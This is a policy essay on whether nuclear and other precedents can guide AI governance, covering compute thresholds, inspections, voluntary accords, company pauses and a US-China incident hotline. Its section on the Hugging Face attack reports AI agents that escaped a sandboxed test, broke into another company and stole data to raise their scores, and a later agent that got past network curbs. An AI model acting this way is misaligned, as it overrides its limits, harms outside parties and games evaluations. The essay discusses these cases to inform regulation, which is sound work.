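| Inspect | Measuring, counting and sampling | Audits of suppliers and of data centres' computing records |

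Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling for a training run. Such a ceiling would work a little like a significant quantity, and the time a data centre needs to reach it would determine how often inspectors had to visit. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips would take nearly eight months to do 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 would take a little over three weeks, and 100,000 would take about two days and eight hours. Monthly visits might be enough for the smallest of these data centres, but the largest would need constant monitoring, which is one reason to build limits into the chips themselves.

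Counting chips would not be enough, as Scher and colleagues also recognise in their draft agreement. A seal shows that plutonium is still in its container, where it is harmless, but someone can use a chip to break the rules without moving it from its registered rack.

The limit on computing would also have to change over time. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but a fixed limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it when tests show that a new model has matched an older one with less computing. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready and that governments may lack the will.

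Their system mostly restricts, whereas the nuclear treaty also offered peaceful technology to countries that accepted inspection. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal copies this part of the deal. Hatz summarises it as three commitments: countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together limit access to chips and other inputs for countries that stay out. Hatz's review also warns that a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide between those with the technology and those without it, which was Bhabha's complaint in 1956.

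### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers on military technology, reject the nuclear model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is useful in nearly every industry, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. They also say that a group of countries can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from everyone else, but AI has no input they can control this way. Smugglers already get advanced chips past American export controls, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the need for chips. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

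Supporters can answer the first objection by limiting inspections to the largest training runs, so a hospital using an existing model would never be inspected. This works if the main danger comes from the most powerful new systems, but not if, as Horowitz and Kahn think likely, criminals and armies can do most of what they want with slightly older models that anyone can download.

Their second objection exaggerates the difference in raw materials. Uranium is fairly common, as the planners of the 1940s learned, and plutonium comes from reactors. Governments have mostly controlled the equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and advanced chips are at least as hard to make. North Korea, though poor and isolated, has built enrichment plants, but nobody expects it to make its own advanced chips soon. The point about better methods is much stronger, because a country that wants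 a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, however clever its scientists are.

The third objection depends on how AI develops. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who want an IAEA for AI want one mainly because they take that possibility seriously. The two sides therefore disagree more about the future of AI than about how inspections work.

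Horowitz and Kahn prefer to strengthen existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also name the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a model, though what happened to its mining rules makes it a mixed one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants societies to prepare their defences before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop it spreading.

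AI Frontiers has also promoted the opposite view, that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This is similar to how the IAEA inspects declared nuclear plants. It would cover the companies everybody knows about, but after Iraq's undeclared nuclear work, a government would also ask whether there were others it didn't know about.

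### Did the treaty need mutual vulnerability first?

Boudreaux and co-authors, in a 2025 RAND study reported by Hatz, think the order of events matters more than the design of the inspections. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Neither could then hope to win by holding out, and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

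The timing fits the view that mutual vulnerability made the treaty possible. Serious talks began three years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building large forces of long-range missiles. But the treaty required far less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan would have, since they kept their weapons and the inspections applied to other countries. Moscow also wanted a treaty that would keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. With only one treaty to study, nobody can separate the effects of these factors from those of mutual vulnerability. The Soviet Union also helped found the IAEA in 1957, well before the nuclear balance was secure, which suggests that rivals can at least build a weak institution early and strengthen it later.

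Some researchers think AI could produce its own kind of mutual vulnerability. Hatz describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power holds back from racing to superintelligence because a rival could sabotage its data centres. If they are right, the condition that Boudreaux and co-authors set might be met without a treaty. But the threat of sabotage would also make inspection harder to accept, because a rival could use a registry of large data centres to choose targets. Iran stopped admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants after foreign powers bombed them.

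## How far is AI like an ocean, an industry or a nuclear reactor?

Nuclear inspections work only if there is material to count, and export bans work only if foreign buyers cannot make the product themselves. Anyone who wants to use either tool for AI has to check whether the same condition holds.

| Property | Oceans | Manufacturing | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI in 2026 | What depends on it |
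|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the capability | Navies, shipowners and mining companies | Private firms and skilled workers | Governments at first, later also power companies | A few private companies | Whether a treaty is enough, or domestic law must also bind companies |
| Whether outsiders can see it being built | They can see ships, but not always their purpose | They can see factories, but not know-how | They can see most large plants, though Iraq hid some work | They can see large data centres, but not the work inside | Inspection |
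| Whether it needs a scarce input | Little beyond money and ships | Skilled workers and machines | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Input control |
| How fast it changes | Over decades | Over years or decades | Quickly until the 1950s, then slowly | Within months | Fixed limits and slow treaties |
| Whether its strategic value levels off | Mostly, once a state has safe passage and its own zone | A lead shrinks as rivals learn | Yes, once a country can retaliate after any attack | Nobody knows | Agreed ceilings |
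| Whether people have seen its danger | Gradually, as fish stocks fell | Yes, but mostly locally | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Partly, in incidents with limited damage | Public support for costly controls |

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed eleven differences between AI and early nuclear technology, seven in the technologies and four in their historical settings. Most still hold, but the ones about secrecy, barriers to entry and relations between the great powers look weaker now.

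### Who builds AI, and who can watch?

Private companies still develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to keep doing so whatever governments did, whereas states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades. A treaty on AI would bind governments, which would then need laws to bind the companies. Congress could give the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly in 1946 because no company yet had a nuclear business to defend, but AI companies already have businesses to defend and lobby governments.

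Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The New York bill's sponsor says the legislature passed a stricter version, which the state weakened after lobbying from OpenAI and others.

Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote that AI had lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. Three years later, Vermeer listed a very high threshold of technology and expertise as a similarity between the two. Vermeer's claim fits training a frontier model, which few organisations can afford, while Zaidi and Dafoe's fits running a finished one, which many can do. A government could license the companies that train frontier models much more easily than everyone who uses one.

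The claim that AI is more public than the bomb has held up worst. Researchers still publish a lot, and anyone can download many strong models. But companies use their most capable systems internally before outsiders hear of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the company Hugging Face. An unreleased research prototype called IM1 carried out most of the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A regulator who watched only public releases would not have known that the prototype existed.

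Zaidi and Dafoe thought nuclear work was easier to verify than AI. Large data centres have narrowed this gap a little. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. But seeing a site doesn't reveal its purpose. The CIA's *Glomar Explorer* operated in plain sight while posing as a mining ship. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions.

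Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to verify compliance with an AI treaty. Hatz cites Baker, who argued in 2023 that it could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Others reply that chips emit no radiation and are harder to find than uranium. Someone could also release a trained model's weights, a risk with no close nuclear parallel.

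### Speed and the value of a lead

A fixed limit suits plutonium better than computing power, because training methods keep improving and reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls to about a third each year. The conference that wrote the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years. If an AI conference took as long and the rate held, which is uncertain, the computing power needed would fall about 20,000-fold before the conference finished.

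Input control and fixed limits therefore work best on the newest abilities. They can delay the spread of an ability, but perhaps not for long, since Chinese developers have recently been only months behind American ones.

Whether countries can agree to a ceiling on a capability depends on whether having more of it eventually stops helping. Zaidi and Dafoe observed that nuclear weapons reach this point once a country has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after the worst attack an enemy could make. Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles would survive such an attack and ten survivors are enough to deter the enemy. The country then needs 100 missiles, and the next 900 add little, so it can accept a ceiling without much loss. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such point for AI.

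There is still no sign of a decisive lead in AI, though people disagree about how much a lead is worth. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to become more valuable gradually, and Ding thinks countries gain mostly by using a technology widely. On either view, a small lead would rarely be decisive, but people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it could be.

The answer affects whether rivals can restrain each other without an outside enforcer. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, points out that rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can reach stability, as the superpowers did with deterrence. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both hold back. A country that cheats gains 5 in the first year but only 1 a year afterwards, because the other stops holding back too. Over ten years, restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. But if whoever is ahead after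 the first year wins for good, the prospect of lower gains in later years no longer deters cheating.

Kluth thinks AI may be closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and either can cause a crash by misjudging the other. That would make accidents as worrying as cheating.

Zaidi and Dafoe expected today's great powers to have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1940s, and to know more about each other. The first claim is harder to believe now than in 2021, because Washington has since restricted chip sales to China, and Kluth quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The second still looks right, since American researchers can download and test many of China's best models, while Truman's advisers had no comparable access to the Soviet bomb programme.

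### Was the attack on Hugging Face an AI Hiroshima?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It ran them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", where they could reach only an internal service for downloading approved programs. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. Booth reports that they then broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores.

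Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who had attacked it, and made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later. According to IBTimes UK, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data, but OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected.

Zaidi and Dafoe expected AI accidents to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI systems adapt. In the attack, the agents did find their way around a barrier that OpenAI had designed to hold them. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that the connection to the download service meant the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. Some of the failure was therefore ordinary poor security, which companies know how to fix.

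Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote that AI's dangers could seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. Loss of control seems less fantastic now that it has happened at a major company.

The attack still did not make the danger visible as Hiroshima did. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for an international body to control the bomb within days of its first use. Ten months later, the United States had a formal plan for such a body. Those proposals also came at the end of a catastrophic war, which Zaidi and Dafoe count as another difference. The AI incidents of 2026 have killed nobody. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an essay from the American journal of that name, argues that the incidents are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure for lasting controls.

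Even so, polls show that Americans are worried about AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that in October 2026, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies.

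It is harder to show that the attack caused this worry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September poll asked about 1,300 people, and if the August poll was a similar size, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Both polls also came after the attack, so neither measured what people thought before it.

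Worry about AI has not led to much federal action either. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Trump opposes slowing down.

Hiroshima also had an obvious cause, which Truman announced the same day, whereas the cause of an AI incident may be unclear. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a technology contact thought superintelligence might be behind a series of outages, though Mullin doubted that they were cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the Federal Aviation Administration's trouble followed a router installation, JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Microsoft ran short of network capacity. People may blame AI for ordinary faults like these and may also fail to recognise a real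 AI attack.

Three Mile Island is a closer nuclear parallel, because the accident there also did little harm outside the site and followed warnings that nobody had passed on. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". The reactor accident led to a new industry inspection body, but not to anything like the international plan of 1946.

An accident may have one advantage over a weapon as a warning, because an AI system that escapes its owner's control is less attractive to rivals. The bombing of Hiroshima, by contrast, encouraged Stalin to build his own atomic bomb. Even so, armed forces may have noticed how well OpenAI's agents could break into computers.

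Something much worse could still happen. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) raised that possibility a month after OpenAI's disclosure, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei knows the technology well and his forecast may come true, but a forecast cannot create the political pressure that an event everyone has seen can.

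### Vermeer's four models

Vermeer doubts that people will ever fear AI the way Hiroshima, later bomb tests and Chernobyl made them fear nuclear technology. He therefore also compares AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The best model for governing a given type of AI depends on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to develop, and whether it needs physical resources that governments can track.

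The nuclear model suits AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that can be tracked. For low-risk AI, one suggested model is the early internet. The US government paid for much of the research and was an important early customer, then handed the main network to private operators in 1995. Engineers still set technical standards by circulating proposals and asking for comments.

The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. Governments might want to restrict its export, but Vermeer warns against this, citing the example of encryption. For about two decades, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. Determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway, while American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. The rules also led engineers to include deliberately weak encryption in technical standards,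 and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023.

Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as the model for such AI. In the mid-1970s biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. The pause held worldwide, largely because there were few researchers and they agreed about the danger. Norms worked less well for editing human embryos, where more people had a stake and many disagreed about the ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created gene-edited babies, and some other researchers had known and not stopped him. AI looks more like embryo editing. When a public letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, even many of its signatories ignored it.

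Vermeer's approach is useful because it doesn't require all AI to resemble one thing, but a given ability can move from one category to another. If computing needs keep falling by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,200 in four years and about 15 in eight, too few for inspectors to check under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Vermeer advises policymakers to watch for such changes, but norms among researchers take years to build, so governments would have to start encouraging them while inspections still worked.

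### Can a precedent help because it does not fit?

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful for AI without a close match between the two, whereas critics of the analogy often list the differences and conclude that it is useless. In a review of 43 works on the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, Hatz finds three such uses. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and cite the plans of 1946 to show that governments have considered radical ideas before. Hatz also argues that researchers can learn from the differences that would make a successful nuclear policy fail for AI.

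The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would not detect the theft of an AI model's weights. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant holds 8 kg less than its accounts show, but a company whose weights are copied still has them. Guards therefore have to watch what leaves instead of counting the stock. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection that carries one gigabit a second could send them out in just over two hours. A connection a thousand times slower would need about three months, which gives the company much longer to notice.

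Comparing AI to atomic energy is only modestly useful. The comparison shows which step of nuclear safeguards fails for AI and why. But any security specialist already knows the reason, which is that copying a file leaves the original in place, and the remedy comes from network engineering. Such comparisons probably help diplomats and lawyers more than engineers.

Hatz's choice of works also limits the review. All 43 draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded some of the analogy's critics. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it can't show whether that history led them to better policies.

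### Choosing a precedent to suit a policy

The main objection to all these comparisons is that anyone can find a precedent for the policy they already prefer. Supporters of an international agency can cite the IAEA, supporters of a national crash programme can cite the Manhattan Project, and people who want to leave companies alone can cite the internet. In September 2026 Kluth argued that nuclear metaphors help people understand the threat from AI, while *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

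Even a single precedent, such as Asilomar, could support either self-regulation by AI companies or their neighbours' demands for inspections. Vermeer presents Asilomar mainly as a success for scientists who agreed among themselves, with help from trusted scientific bodies. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, regard the conference as a small part of a longer public process. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of residents, doctors, officials and researchers then met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted the board's rules, which included local inspections that the federal guidelines did not require. Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

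Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend studying several precedents together. That makes it harder to overlook an inconvenient one, but an advocate can still choose several that support the same conclusion. A stricter method is to name the property a lesson depends on and check whether AI has it before applying the lesson.

The 200-mile economic zones are a poor model for governing frontier AI. They have lasted largely because every coastal state got one, and about 150 countries have a coast. A similar rule for AI would let each country govern it within its own borders, but most frontier AI companies are in the United States or China. Other countries would gain little from such a rule and would still face the risks from models developed abroad. The zones may be a better model for governing data centres, which many countries have.

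Comparing AI one property at a time does not remove bias, because people can also disagree about whether AI has a property. Nobody can yet prove, for instance, whether its strategic value will level off. But evidence can settle some of these disagreements, which it can't do for the question of whether AI is "like" a bomb. Someone who proposes chip inspections, for example, should have to say how many chips a dangerous model will need in 2030, and what number would be too small for inspectors to find.

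## What do these cases imply for the AI rules now being made?

In 2026, governments and AI companies had to decide whether to fix a numerical limit in law, how far to rely on companies' promises, whether to slow development together, and what rival powers could usefully agree on. Similar choices arose in the earlier cases, and that history can help with each decision, but only under certain conditions.

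### Writing a number into law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Nobody can measure that risk directly before a model exists, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it considers that model just as capable.

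Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limits on computing to limits based on safety tests, because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. A developer also knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, so a regulator can step in early.

The drawback is that training methods keep improving. If they become *g* times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need this much after *t* years:

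*C(t) = 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ*

If *g* is 3, about what Scher and colleagues estimate, training a model with the same ability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. If *g* is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10²³. A data centre with 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need nearly eight months to train the original model, but only 26 days to train the later one if *g* is 3, and less than a week if *g* is 6. In either case, the later model would fall below the EU's threshold, although it could do everything the original could.

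In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made this problem worse by combining two thresholds. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The two conditions described roughly the same models at the time, but analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A developer could then have exceeded the computing threshold but escaped the law because training cost less than $100 million. An early draft had also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but legislators dropped that clause under political pressure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as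 dangerous.

A fixed number works if what it measures keeps its meaning, as the IAEA's figure for plutonium has. The EU's threshold is more like the 1958 exploitability clause, which covered more of the seabed each time drilling improved. Part XI's production ceilings depended on predicting when an industry would appear. The EU does not have to predict when powerful models will arrive, but it does have to keep up with how efficiently developers train them.

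### Review clauses, sunset dates and triggers

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers lawmakers gave it in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that this does not need the full approval of the European Parliament. Parliament and the member states' governments still have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

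That may be too slow. If methods become three times more efficient each year, the Commission would have to revise the number every seven or eight months to keep it within a factor of two of its original meaning. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would have to do so every four or five months. It could instead set the number low enough to last until the next review. With yearly reviews and a threefold improvement, a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would, at the end of the year, still cover a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today. At first, it would also cover some less capable models. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a large safety margin, but their reason is that the ability tests that would guide each revision are still imprecise.

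A review clause only obliges someone to look at the rule again. SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 after the veto, tells the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them. It is also safer to tie a review to a calendar date than to an event that may not happen. The countdown to Part XI's review conference never started because it depended on commercial mining.

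A sunset date is stronger, because the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The Price-Anderson Act is an encouraging example, because reactor companies wanted the government's cover to continue and had to return to Congress, which could ask for better terms. But sunset dates suit benefits better than restrictions, because companies restrained by a limit on AI training could wait for it to expire and lobby against its renewal.

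For a restriction, it may be better if the limit tightens by default. A law could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year unless the regulator published reasons to stop. After five years, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²². The regulator would need the power to stop the reductions because, if progress in training methods had slowed by then, the law would cover harmless university projects.

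Lawmakers can also include a trigger that changes the rule when a stated event occurs. For example, the threshold could fall whenever a model below it passes tests that only larger models had passed before. The dispute over Nauru's two-year deadline suggests that lawmakers should specify who decides whether the trigger has been met and exactly what happens next.

### Promises before and after they become costly

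In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals will build the most powerful models. The new policy is also easier to believe, because it does not require Anthropic to fall behind. But it will rarely lead to a pause when competition is close, which is when companies have the most reason to hurry their safety work.

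The White House tried a collective promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including controls to stop it hacking other systems.
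2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers expressly requires a company to delay a model.

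A company will keep a costly promise if breaking it costs more. Suppose a company can earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a promised test and releasing a model three months early, with a 50% chance of being caught. Being caught would then have to cost the company more than $4 billion to deter it. Some of that loss might come from customers leaving. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, though it would have a weaker case against one that openly withdrew a promise, as Anthropic did.

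The nuclear industry's own inspection body worked partly because its members feared stricter regulation. AI companies have less to fear from Washington while the president opposes new restrictions. IANS quotes the accord as saying, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The prospect of a law would be more credible if the accord set a date or a trigger for it.

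The accord could still help safety engineers inside the companies, much as the treaty limiting missile defences helped officials who opposed their own governments' programmes. This works only if the accord's wording is specific. An engineer can point to a missing audit, but will find it much harder to prove that the company's controls are not "robust".

### Can companies slow down together?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

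OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past a network restriction during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Dario Amodei proposed a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according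 to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that companies could coordinate a slowdown, because each company was responding mainly to problems with its own systems, decided for itself when to restart, and did not have to trust a rival to stay paused.

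Frontier AI has few developers, as did the genetic research that biologists paused in the 1970s, but AI developers disagree about the danger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his essay and a response from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

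Trump takes the opposite view. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said at the signing of the accord, according to IANS. His fear of losing to China deserves to be taken seriously. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep going at full speed while American companies slow to half speed, the American lead would disappear after fourteen months. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk if Chinese developers depend on American research and models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy. Still, a slowdown by American companies alone could gain only a limited amount of time.

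Coordination would also raise antitrust problems. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like one. Congress or the administration would probably have to approve such a pact, and the president opposes slowing down.

Amodei's first step could make the second more practical. The parties to the 1939 secrecy plan had no way to check that distant laboratories were keeping quiet, but an evaluator inside an AI company could see whether a training run had stopped. This would reassure rivals only if the information reached them as well as the host company. The companies would also have to agree in advance on what evidence would end a pause, because otherwise the one most eager to restart would decide when it ended for everyone.

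### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House used the term "super intelligence".

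On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a way to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences.

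Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports both speeches. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

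Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and they have yet to settle which decisions count or how much human involvement is enough. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

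The next round of the China-US AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News (2026, in Chinese). Neither government appears to have announced any results from it. The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

This record is very modest, but modest talks between rivals have been useful before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Neither agreement required either country to give up a weapon, so both agreements avoided the transition problem that had divided the two countries in 1946.

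An AI hotline has the same advantage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would currently convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An early message could prevent retaliation for an accident, which would benefit both countries regardless of which was ahead in AI.

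But a hotline is useful only if the government answering it knows what happened. An army usually knows when it has lost control of a missile, but private companies run most frontier AI, so the government may not know when an AI system causes an incident. OpenAI noticed unusual activity from its agents three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official answering the hotline in those three days could honestly have denied any knowledge of the attack, and Beijing might have thought the official was lying. For the hotline to work well, the United States first needs rules that make companies report such incidents to the government quickly. Existing state laws would not cover many of them. California's, for example, mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or that increase the risk of a catastrophe.

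The two sides also have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in the same article, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A narrow definition could miss early signs of something serious, while a broad one could require each side to reveal weaknesses the other might exploit. They could begin with incidents that have crossed a border, since the other country has probably noticed those.

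Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The nuclear hotline was set up five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so such a channel can exist long before a treaty and may never lead to one.

### Should rule-makers wait for an accident?

People who want to wait to regulate AI can point to steamboats. Steamboat boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century, and Congress learned how to regulate them mainly from these disasters.

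In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That year Congress passed its first steamboat safety law, which required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors, some of whom had doubtful qualifications.

In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson River. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much more precise law. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with pressurised water, and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Enforcement still varied from place to place. In 1865 the badly repaired *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871,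 and the US Coast Guard still does its work.

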